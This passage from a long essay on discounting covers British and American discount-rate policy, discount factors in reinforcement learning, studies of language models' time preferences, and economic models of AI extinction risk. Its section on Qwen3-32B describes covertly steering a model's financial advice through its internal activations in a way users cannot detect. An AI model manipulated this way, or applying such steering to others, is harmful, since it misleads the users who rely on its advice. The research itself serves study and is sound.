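The review mainly argues that a present value estimates how much a project would improve social welfare, as the Treasury understands welfare, and that the Treasury should have one view of that. If people worry that a project is unfair to a later generation, officials should show when its costs and benefits arrive, without discounting, and discuss the fairness openly. The review also aims for consistency between departments, since a choice of two rates would tempt a department to use whichever one favors its project.

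These are sensible reasons for having a single default rate, but weaker reasons for hiding how much depends on it. An artificially simple example is a reservoir that costs £100 million now and brings £1 billion of benefits, all in a hundred years. At the recommended rates, the benefits are worth £78 million today, so the reservoir fails a cost-benefit test. Setting δ to zero lowers every rate by half a percentage point, which makes the benefits worth £127 million, and the reservoir passes. An undiscounted table would show a minister that the benefits come late, but not that the result depends on a value judgement about which the experts disagree.

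Over thirty years, the same change in δ raises a benefit's present value by only 16%, so the test would rarely matter for a road or a school. Over a hundred years, it raises the value by 63%. A compromise for long projects would be to keep one official rate and also report the value of δ at which the project breaks even, which is about 0.25% for the reservoir. A minister could then see how the decision depends on δ, and no department could choose its own rate.

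Other contributors to the review wanted to change δ itself. In CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, researchers at the London School of Economics supported the welfare approach but argued for zero pure time preference. With the review's other values unchanged, that would lower the rate from 1.875% to 1.375%.

The old test, which used the old formula with δ at zero, gave 3%, which is now the headline rate for the first thirty years. Officials who ran the test in 2025 already had a present value close to the one they would calculate today. The match is a coincidence, because the headline rate is now 3% for a different reason, and setting δ to zero would now lower it to 2.5%.

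The Treasury has accepted the new rate. In September 2026 it announced the cut as part of plans to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October it published its formal response and updated the Green Book. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

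### The American sequence

The American government has changed its rates more abruptly. In September 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the president, issued Circular A-4. These instructions required agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of major rules at two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The 3% was roughly the average real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years. The 7% was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital.

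The two rates can lead to opposite conclusions. In the drains example, avoiding $50,000 of damage in forty years is worth about $15,300 today at 3% and $3,300 at 7%. The drains cost $10,000, so they are worth installing at 3% but not at 7%. The circular left officials to decide which result deserved more attention.

In 2009, the Obama administration set up a working group of federal agencies to estimate the social cost of carbon. The group counted damage anywhere in the world and used discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. By the end of that administration, its central estimate was about $50 per ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

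President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017 and told agencies to follow Circular A-4. They began to count only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the old and new estimates in 2020. At the same 3% rate, the estimate had fallen from about $50 to about $7. At 7%, the new estimate was around $1.

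President Biden restored the working group in January 2021, and the group soon published an interim value of $51. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Circular A-4 with a version that set a single main rate of 2%, with lower rates for very distant effects. Officials kept the old method of averaging thirty years of real bond yields but applied it to more recent data. Their first draft, in April 2023, gave a rate of 1.7%. They then used a different measure of inflation, which raised the rate to 2%.

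They also dropped the 7% rate. If a regulation displaced private investment, agencies were to convert the lost investment into the consumption it would have produced and then discount that consumption at 2%.

A month later the Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates of the social cost of carbon. Its central figure for 2020 was $190 at a 2% discount rate, with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Its economists adjusted δ and η until their model matched the bond market, which gave a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24 for the 2% case. So a method based on interest rates produced a δ close to Stern's and almost exactly the η that Freeman and Groom later chose for Britain.

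A separate study that used similar methods shows roughly how much of the rise from $51 to $190 came from discounting. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, estimated $80 at a 3% rate and $185 at 2%. Better estimates of damage, growth and the climate therefore raised the old $51 by a little more than half, and the lower discount rate then more than doubled the result.

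President Trump reversed all of this on returning to office. An executive order of 20 January 2025 disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to consider abandoning the social cost of carbon. A second order, on 31 January, directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. In May 2025 the office instructed agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a law plainly required it.

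| Period | Main discount rates | Damage counted | Cost per ton for 2020 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2017 | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Worldwide | About $50 at 3% |
| 2017 to January 2021 | 3%, 7% | United States only | About $7 at 3%, $1 at 7% |
| 2021 to late 2023 | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Worldwide | $51 at 3% |
| From December 2023 | 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% | Worldwide | $190 at 2% |
| From May 2025 | 3%, 7% | None, unless a law requires it | No general value |

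(The dollar figures allow for inflation in slightly different ways, which makes little difference here.)

### New evidence or a new government

Two of these changes are the clearest cases of governments following evidence, because the same officials would have made them if they had stayed in office and repeated their old calculation with new data. The old British growth figure used data that ended in 1999, and the American 3% was based on real bond yields, which fell over the following decades.

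Other changes involved judgement as well as data. Britain raised η partly because of new studies and partly for consistency within one manual. The United States dropped the 7% rate because it changed its method. Private capital was still earning high returns, so economists who thought the old method sound had no reason in the data to abandon it. There is a good argument for the new method, but it rests on economics rather than on changes in yields.

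The US estimate of the social cost of carbon changed sharply in 2017 and 2021, when new presidents took office. It fell from $50 to $7 without a change in the discount rate, because officials stopped counting harm to foreigners. That was a decision about whose losses matter, and the next administration reversed it. In 2025, officials returned to a 3% discount rate without a new calculation. That rate was derived from bond yields between 1973 and 2002, and the same method applied to recent yields would have given about 2%.

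Politics can affect when a rate changes, even if the change follows the evidence. Biden ordered a review of the regulatory guidance on his first day in office. Britain's review began after people who wanted more long-term investment complained that the rate was too high, and slower growth then happened to justify a lower one. If growth had been faster than expected, the correct rate would have been higher, but it isn't obvious that anyone would have complained that the existing rate was too low. This is the best argument for Britain's new five-year schedule, which will require officials to update the rate whether or not ministers expect to like the result.

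The American reversals would be a problem for an AI delegate that simply adopted the official rate, because its assessment of the family's drains would have changed twice in three years while the building, the flood and the family's wishes stayed the same. In 2022 the drains would have been worth buying at one official rate but not at the other. At the end of 2023 the delegate would have bought them, because at 2% the avoided damage was worth $22,600. By February 2025 the answer would again have depended on which of two rates it used.

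## How patience is built into AI systems and measured

Some AI systems already have a discount rate because engineers need one to train them. In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) acts in a series of steps and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training changes the agent so that it collects more total reward. The discount factor γ determines how much a later reward adds to that total.

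### The discount factor

The total is a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

total = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

R₀ is the reward at the present step and R₃ is the reward three steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value, and one a hundred steps away counts for about 37%.

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so a steady reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100. The horizon is only a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond it still carry more than a third of the total weight.

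Economists' rates apply per year, whereas γ applies per step. The conversion, with the step length in years, is

γ = e^(−δ × step length)

or, working backwards, δ = −ln γ / step length. This gives δ if the reward measures well-being. If the reward is in dollars, γ discounts goods and the same equation gives r.

How patient a γ of 0.99 makes a system therefore depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, a reward a year away has a weight of 0.99. If a step is a day, γ applies 365 times and the weight is about 0.025. This difference can change whether the family's drains, which cost $10,000 and prevent $50,000 of damage in forty years, appear worth buying.

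| Step length, with γ = 0.99 | Equivalent yearly rate | Value today of the avoided damage |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1% | $33,400 |
| Quarter | 4% | $10,000 |
| Month | 12% | $400 |
| Day | 367% | Practically nothing |

With γ at 0.99, an agent that acts once a year should install the drains, but one that acts once a month should not. An engineer might switch from yearly to monthly steps so that the agent reacts faster to leaks, leave γ at 0.99 out of habit, and unintentionally reverse the decision about the drains. An agent that acts daily would need a γ of about 0.999997 to weight later well-being as Stern did.

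### Convergence and preference

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare how biology, economics and machine learning treat delay. They find that engineers mostly treat the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning as a setting "chosen for computational convenience".

Discounting is mathematically convenient. Without it, the rewards of an agent that never stops acting can add up to infinity, which is the problem Koopmans and Diamond found with endless generations. Any discount factor γ below 1 prevents this, because discounted rewards of at most U per step add up to at most U/(1 − γ).

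A lower γ also speeds up the calculation. Many training methods estimate the value of each situation by repeated approximation. In the standard version, each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes up to about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

Training rewards the agent for acting as if later results mattered less, whether the discount factor γ was chosen for speed or on ethical grounds. This does little harm in a board game that ends after eighty moves, but it can change how a delegate manages a building.

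Tannira and Bettencourt work through a case in which patience decides whether an agent tries anything new. Suppose that the family's usual plumber does work worth 0.7 per visit, on a scale from 0 to 1. An untried plumber has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and a single visit reveals which. Trying the newcomer costs an expected 0.6 on that visit. It brings an expected gain of 0.03 on every later visit, because there is a 10% chance of an improvement of 0.3. The discounted value of those later gains is

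0.03 × γ / (1 − γ)

which is 0.27 at γ = 0.9 and 2.97 at γ = 0.99. So the delegate keeps the old plumber at the lower γ and tries the new one at the higher γ. An engineer who lowered γ to save computing time would also have made the delegate more conservative about contractors.

Engineers can avoid some of this by training on tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, or by having the agent maximise its average reward per step. Neither method needs a γ below 1. They can also read γ as the chance that the task continues for another step, which makes its value partly a matter of fact.

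### A definition of an aligned government

The two roles can merge, as they do in one proposal for AI in government. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) imagine an agent that sets taxes and public spending. They call it aligned if and only if it always acts to maximise society's expected future discounted welfare. At each step they combine the citizens' utilities into one number, which they multiply by γ for every step of delay "to model the fact that humans prefer immediate reward".

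Since the formula discounts welfare rather than money, γ plays the same role as δ. The justification is much too weak for that, because people's frequent wish to have their own pleasures sooner gives a government no reason to care less about the pleasures of people in 2126. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the problem by assuming that the population and its preferences never change, so nobody in their model is born later. If a real government adopted the definition, an agent that gave every year's welfare equal weight would count as misaligned.

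The claim about human preferences also doesn't say what γ should be. It is equally consistent with 0.9 and 0.9999, and with steps of a day or a decade. (A single γ for everybody also ignores differences in patience between citizens, which are a problem of their own.)

The same γ then does mathematical work. It keeps total welfare finite, with a ceiling of U/(1 − γ), and it appears in the main theorem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a nearly optimal policy exists, and that an agent can compute it, if the agent's forecasts of society are accurate enough. The error in the forecasts has to stay below

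ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ε is the shortfall in welfare that people will tolerate and ΔW is the gap between the best and worst possible totals. (The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from true ones.) If ε stays at the same fraction of ΔW, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permitted error 10,000 times smaller.

Anyone who wants a safety guarantee has a strong reason to choose an impatient agent, unrelated to what citizens prefer. It would be more honest to choose δ first, calculate γ from it and the step length, and then accept whatever accuracy the theorem requires.

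### Patience without a stated rate

A language model that acts as an agent has no such number to inspect. Its developers may use reinforcement learning, but any γ in that training applies to steps of text or tool use, not to years. If a family asks a language model to manage its building, no setting in the model specifies how much weight to give flood damage forty years away.

The model still has to decide, and its decisions will be more or less patient. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), traces such tendencies to the human writing in the training data and to the later stage in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers intend only some of these tendencies. Instructions from the developer or the principal can also change them, so the only way to find out how patient a model is in practice is to measure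 it.

### Money now or later

Psychologists measure human patience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave it to several language models. Scoring the answers means finding the value of k that best fits them in the formula

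weight = 1 / (1 + k × days of delay)

A higher k means less patience. The curve is a hyperbola, so the discount rate starts high and falls as the delay grows. The human figures come from an earlier study by Kirby and colleagues.

| Respondent | k per day | Weight after 30 days | Weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
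| Human controls | 0.013 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

(Qwen3 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 4B version has about four billion parameters and the 8B version about eight billion, which makes both small.)

The models were several times as patient as people on this test, but extremely impatient by the standards of the climate dispute. A weight of 0.63 after one year means that the model chooses to wait that long only for at least 58% interest. The weight would be 0.986 at Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and 0.943 at his critics' rate of 6%.

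Because the curve flattens, the average discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens. A k of 0.0016 implies an average of about 8% a year over forty years and 4% over a century, and the 4% is within the range that climate economists argue about. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because the questionnaire's delays run only to about six months. The figure for a century therefore comes almost entirely from the shape of the formula, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues say it is an open question whether that formula fits language models.

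If it does fit, the models are time-inconsistent. Offered $100 today or $130 in a year, an agent with a k of 0.0016 values the $130 at $82 and takes the $100. If both payments are ten years further away, it values them at about $15 and $18 and plans to wait for the $130, but when the ten years are up, it will take the $100.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues got very different results when they varied the later payment in the same 27 choices, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B's average k was 0.076, thirty times the questionnaire's figure. A few extreme answers account for much of that increase, but even the median, 0.018, indicates less patience than the human controls showed.

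When asked to reason in writing first, Qwen3-4B often wouldn't wait for any amount offered. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. In an earlier question about the same $31, it had mentioned possible inflation as a reason not to wait seven days. In another case, while playing a heroin patient, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, with nearly the same written reasoning both times.

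So the low k from the questionnaire can't be taken as a stable trait of Qwen3-4B. An AI delegate built on it might look prudent in a standard test and then turn down a very good investment because someone asked it to explain itself.

### Personas and instructions

Telling a model to play a particular person can change its patience, though often not in the way the person's description would suggest. In the standard questionnaire, playing a heroin patient raised the discount rate k about 1.6-fold in both Qwen3 models, fairly close to the roughly twofold gap between real patients and controls. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing as the same patient, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions and described waiting as part of its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 at once.

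Directly instructing a model to be patient or impatient is no more reliable. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told each model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, then calculated the discount factor its answers implied. Their scale ran from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible gap between the two conditions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both of which reason before they answer, came close to that gap. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future.

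The two models that followed the instruction also became more patient when given the role of a finance minister and less patient when given the role of someone living through a national disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no consistent difference. Several other models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, or gave scattered answers to identical prompts. The stakes were a few cents, so the results may be weak evidence about larger decisions. They still suggest a risk for a delegate that follows instructions well. If a family mentions that it is in a crisis, the model might become less patient about the drains too, although the crisis will be over long before the flood.

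### Choices on a user's behalf

Most of these tests treat the model as if the money were its own. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) put six models closer to the position of an AI delegate. They told each model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions, had just arrived for an appointment, and could get a partial refund by waiting longer. They varied the refund and the wait, repeated every question five times, and calculated the refund at which the model was equally likely to accept or refuse.

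| Model | Refund for a 60-minute wait | Same question, with the user speaking in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

The price for waiting varied between models by a factor of more than fifty. In the first-person version, it rose for two models, fell for three and stayed about the same for Llama. Llama's price also changed with the language, from about €1 in English to about €6 in French and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Some models also refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes and, when asked why, answered that the offer seemed suspicious.

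These prices measure something other than time preference, because an hour in a waiting room is unpleasant in itself and even a perfectly patient person would want compensation for it. But many of a delegate's decisions involve both delay and inconvenience, and the experiment shows how much the result can depend on which model the principal uses. Developers have since replaced all six models with stronger ones, which may do better.

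Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested financial advice more directly. They gave Qwen3-32B 768 versions of a question in which a user describes an offer of one sum now or another sum later and asks which to choose. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years. On average, the model recommended waiting once the later sum was at least 2.67 times the immediate one.

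They then changed the model's patience without changing the question. They had recorded the model's internal activity while it processed short-term and long-term answers to other questions, and calculated the average difference between the two. Adding a large multiple of that difference to its activity while the model answered lowered the average threshold from 2.67 to 1.12. Subtracting it raised the threshold to 8.34. A user would see only the advice and could not tell that somebody had adjusted the model.

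The thresholds average over very different delays, so they aren't discount rates. Wanting 2.67 times as much money to wait implies a discount rate of about 10% a year if the wait is ten years, and 167% a year if it is one year.

### Choices that fit no discount function

Some results don't fit any positive discount rate, constant or declining. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, varying the delay and the extra payment. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, like a person who wants $10 extra to wait a week but only $5 extra to wait a month. The larger Qwen3-8B required more compensation for longer delays, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

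In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through an AI version of the marshmallow test 19,200 times. Each agent could take a reward of 1 at any point or wait about twenty simulated minutes for a reward of 2. About 76% waited until the end. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in during any given minute by 66. Agents that craved sweets or could see what other agents were doing also gave in more often.

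About 12.5% took the smaller reward at the first opportunity, which ordinary impatience could explain. Another 11.6% waited for a while and then took it, which is harder to explain. If waiting is worthwhile with twenty minutes to go, it should be even more so with ten, because the larger reward is closer and the smaller one hasn't grown. This holds for both constant and hyperbolic discounting. A more likely explanation is that the model had a small chance of taking the smaller reward at every step, and these chances added up. In that case, an AI delegate that makes thousands of decisions could abandon a long plan by accident, even if it would rarely choose to do so at any one step.

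The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the delay does. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the ten-year option 94% of the time if it came second and 17% of the time if it came first. The model was mostly choosing whichever option came last, so an average of the two figures would wrongly suggest mild patience. Order had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which picked the ten-year option 96% of the time when it came second and 92% when it came first.

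Even a consistent answer to this question has little bearing on the climate dispute. Anyone with a discount rate below about 18% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years, so Stern and Nordhaus would both choose it.

When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option about half the time. Choosing that option is an error about what the money can do by the deadline, but a researcher who saw only the choices could easily mistake it for patience.

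A model may take a quick reward because it heavily discounts later ones or because it hasn't worked out what will happen later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two in repeated games about shared resources. For each model, they estimate a discount factor and, separately, the probability that it looks only one step ahead. The distinction matters because better planning would fix a failure to look ahead, but would only help an impatient delegate get early rewards more effectively.

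Abels and colleagues also found that standard questionnaires about fairness, other people's payoffs and the environment did not consistently predict how models behaved in the games. This is only indirect evidence about patience, but it gives a reason to doubt that a delegate's answers to 27 questions about money would predict how it runs a building for forty years.

Cook and colleagues inferred patience from a longer task, a simulated job search. The model receives a series of wage offers and can accept one or wait for a better one. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100 a day, one arrives each period, and an accepted job lasts forever. A searcher with a γ of 0.9 should accept anything above about $63, and one with a γ of 0.99 should hold out for about $87. No constant γ fits a searcher who turns down $80 and later accepts $70. Cook and colleagues could estimate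 discount factors from the models' decisions, but found these decisions harder to reconcile with any stable preference than those in simpler games about dividing money.

### What choices about money measure

Even consistent answers about money would not reveal δ. Suppose a woman can save and borrow at 5%, and someone offers her $100 today or $110 in a year. She should take the $110 however impatient she is. If she wants to spend the money now, she can borrow $100, repay $105 out of the $110, and keep the other $5. Her choice shows that she knows the interest rate, but it doesn't show how much she cares about next year.

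Without easy credit, choices between earlier and later rewards reflect more than impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt show that expecting slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as discounting it faster, so an experimenter who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart. Doubt about payment has a similar effect. The models' one-year weight of 0.63 could come entirely from an assumed 37% chance that the promised money never arrives.

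Poverty can make a patient person look very impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt extend the Ramsey rule to people who have to spend a minimum amount m to get by:

r = δ + η × g × c / (c − m)

Suppose two women both have a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and spending that grows by 2% a year. One is rich enough to ignore the minimum, so she needs a return of 5% to be willing to save a little more. The other spends $2,000 a month and needs $1,800 of it for rent and food, so the last fraction is 2,000/200, or 10, and she needs a return of 41%. An AI delegate that watched only their choices might conclude that the poorer woman cares less about her old age, even though the two care equally.

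A language model has no rent to pay or old age to save for, so it isn't clear whose money is at stake. Cook and colleagues note that models often recognise standard economics problems from their training data and may give the textbook answer instead of responding to the situation in front of them. A k of 0.0016 may therefore largely reflect what people have written about sensible saving.

A better test of δ would leave money out. A researcher could ask the delegate to choose between relieving a tenant's migraine this year and relieving an equally bad migraine for a different tenant in 2066, with both treatments certain to work. Varying the order of the options, the wording and the language would show whether the answer was stable. None of these experiments asked models a question like this.

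## How much of the right patience is a matter of fact

None of the experiments that offered language models a choice between money now and money later measured δ. That would matter less if an AI delegate could calculate the right discount rate, or learn it by watching its principal, because nobody would then have to make a value judgement about patience. Facts determine much of the discount rate r and sometimes make δ irrelevant, but they never determine δ itself.

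### Growth of 30% a year

Under the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, very fast growth can make δ a negligible part of r. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that does every economically valuable job better than people. Output could then grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, or 20% to 30% a year by their estimate, which is based on past progress in computing. If growth is 30% and η is 1.5, ηg is 45%, so it hardly matters whether δ is 0.1% or 2%.

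With η at 1.5 and ordinary growth of 2%, whether the family should install the $10,000 drains depends on δ. Avoiding $50,000 of damage in forty years is worth about $14,700 today if δ is 0.1% and $7,100 if it is 2%. With growth of 30%, the avoided damage is worth a cent or two at either value of δ, because the family would be so rich by then that it would barely notice the flood. This assumes that the family shares in the boom. If its income stays flat and it can't invest at the boom's high returns, its own g is zero and r equals δ.

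Survival is different. The term ηg describes how little one extra unit of goods matters to people who already have a lot, whereas extinction takes away everything they have. With η at 1.5, the standard utility function is

u = 2(1 − 1/√C)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth exactly nothing. However rich people become, a year of life is never worth more than 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that when η is above 1, the value of the whole future has a ceiling:

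value of survival < 1 / (δ(η − 1))

At η = 1.5, the ceiling is 1,000 if δ is 0.2% and 40 if δ is 5%. Growth doesn't appear in the formula, so the value of survival still depends on δ even if the economy grows explosively.

Growiec and Prettner calculated what this means for a planner choosing between two options. The planner can keep an economy that grows by 1.75% a year with no risk of extinction, or hand control to AI, which brings much faster growth until everyone dies on a known date. The table shows how many years away extinction must be for the two options to be equally good, with η at 1.5.

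| δ | AI growth of 5% | AI growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,784 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 677 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 228 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 141 years | 118 years |

Raising growth from 5% to 30% brings the acceptable date forward by at most 17%, while raising δ from 0.2% to 5% brings it forward by a factor of about thirty.

The exact dates are not very reliable. They are consistent with a starting value of C of about 47,000, which means people today already have 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring. If C were 100 instead, the date at a δ of 3% and growth of 30% would fall from 196 years to about 93. But δ would matter just as much, since the date would still range from about 2,000 years at a δ of 0.2% to 56 years at 5%.

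The choice of η matters even more in a gamble where AI either kills everyone immediately or brings 30% growth forever. With δ at 3%, the planner accepts a 0.28% chance of extinction if η is 1.5 and a 45% chance if η is 1, because well-being has no ceiling when η is 1. Making the planner more patient by lowering δ from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88% when η is 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% when η is 1.5. When η is 1.5, slower growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction for faster growth.

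Most studies of how individuals handle risk put η above 1. But Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people's willingness to accept ups and downs in their own consumption may be weak evidence of how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

### Hazards that depend on the decision

In these calculations, the planner's alternative to AI is a world with no risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner explain that adding a constant yearly risk m from other causes, such as asteroids or nuclear war, has the same effect as raising δ by m, which is how Stern arrived at 0.1%. The effect is the same only if the planner's decision doesn't change m.

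Suppose instead that safe AI would remove the other risks, for example by preventing pandemics. Extending their calculation to this case, with η at 1.5 and growth of 30%, gives the following limits on the immediate extinction risk from AI that a planner would accept.

| δ | No other risk | AI removes a risk of 0.01% a year | AI removes a risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 4.8% | 33% |
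| 1% | 0.22% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The most patient planner is the most cautious about AI in the column with no other risk, but the most willing to gamble in the other two, because it cares most about removing a danger that would otherwise last for centuries. So a delegate given only its principal's δ couldn't tell whether more patience meant more caution.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that this benefit is large. They expect humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks. They think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that AI without a guarantee of safety would probably shorten it to decades. These are empirical claims that better evidence could change.

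A hazard rate can also change over time because people respond to it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, new technology raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, but society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption. A poor society needs all its consumption and gives up none. As people get richer, each unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls. In one illustrative simulation, with δ at 2% and η at 1.5, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, that chance would be zero. An analyst who built a constant 0.1% into the discount rate would therefore give the distant future far too little weight.

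In this model wealth partly substitutes for patience, since a permanent rise in technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a lower δ. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) adds that stopping growth isn't safe once a dangerous technology exists, and that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive. This seriously challenges any comparison that treats a world without AI as riskless. But the argument assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger, and the 2024 version shows that speeding up dangerous technology without speeding up protection can make catastrophe certain.

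An AI delegate can create a hazard on a much smaller scale. Suppose the city condemns 1% of well-kept buildings and 4% of neglected ones each year. At Stern's 1.4%, the flood damage avoided by installing drains is worth $28,700 before allowing for condemnation. Allowing for it reduces the value to about $19,200 in a well-kept building, where the delegate should install the drains, and to only $5,600 in a neglected one, where it shouldn't. A delegate that had skimped on maintenance could measure a 4% hazard, add it to the discount rate, and conclude that skimping was wise. To avoid this, it has to estimate the hazard separately under each plan and then compare the plans.

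### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study people who care equally about every date but can't see the future clearly. Such a person makes a guess, s, about how good a future event will be. The guess is right on average, but its error grows with distance. A sensible forecaster therefore doesn't take s at face value and moves it towards μ, the average for events of that kind:

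best estimate = μ + D(t) · (s − μ)

Here D(t) is 1 / (1 + error variance / variance among such events). If the error variance grows in proportion to time, this becomes

D(t) = 1 / (1 + at)

where a is the error variance added each year, divided by the variance among events. When μ is zero, the average estimate is the true value multiplied by D(t). That is the hyperbolic curve psychologists use to describe impatience, though nobody in the model is impatient. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard model to these people's choices would mistake D(t) for a true discount function.

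One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would reduce well-being by 4 units, and avoiding it would reduce well-being by 2. Most potholes are small, with an average harm of 1, and the driver sees them poorly, with an error variance nine times the variance among potholes. On average, the driver estimates the harm at 1.3 and drives straight on. If better eyesight reduced the error variance to equal the variance among potholes, the average estimate would be 2.5 and the driver would swerve, appearing more patient without caring any more about the future.

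An AI delegate might improve its foresight by averaging many forecasts. If their errors are independent, averaging n forecasts divides a by n. The table assumes that a starts at 0.1 per year.

| Forecasts averaged | Apparent weight on an event 10 years away | Apparent weight on an event 40 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The real gain would be smaller, because a model that answers the same question a hundred times repeats many of its mistakes.

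Evidence from people and animals fits the theory reasonably well. Monkeys that chose between abstract rewards on a computer seemed to discount by 10% per second, but the same monkeys discounted very little when researchers presented the choice as a search for food. People also choose more patiently after having more time to think. When researchers taught older workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments, the workers' labour supply rose by four percentage points the next year. The lesson is unlikely to have made them care more about their old age.

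Better foresight can make a forecaster seem less patient. Suppose events of some kind are usually worth 1, but a particular one is worth only 0.5. A poor forecaster overrates that event more the further away it is, so a better forecaster will seem to care about it less. If a new model's answers about the future differ from its predecessor's, its developers should therefore check its forecasts before they conclude that its values have changed.

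The theory also suggests how much less a delegate should trust distant forecasts. The delegate can shrink each predicted effect according to how accurate similar forecasts have been. Well-evidenced predictions of harm, such as those based on the decay of nuclear waste, would then shrink very little.

But Gabaix and Laibson assume perfect patience, so their theory can't show that δ ought to be zero. A delegate with perfect foresight and a δ of 2% would still give well-being in forty years less than half the weight of well-being today.

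### Rules derived from a goal

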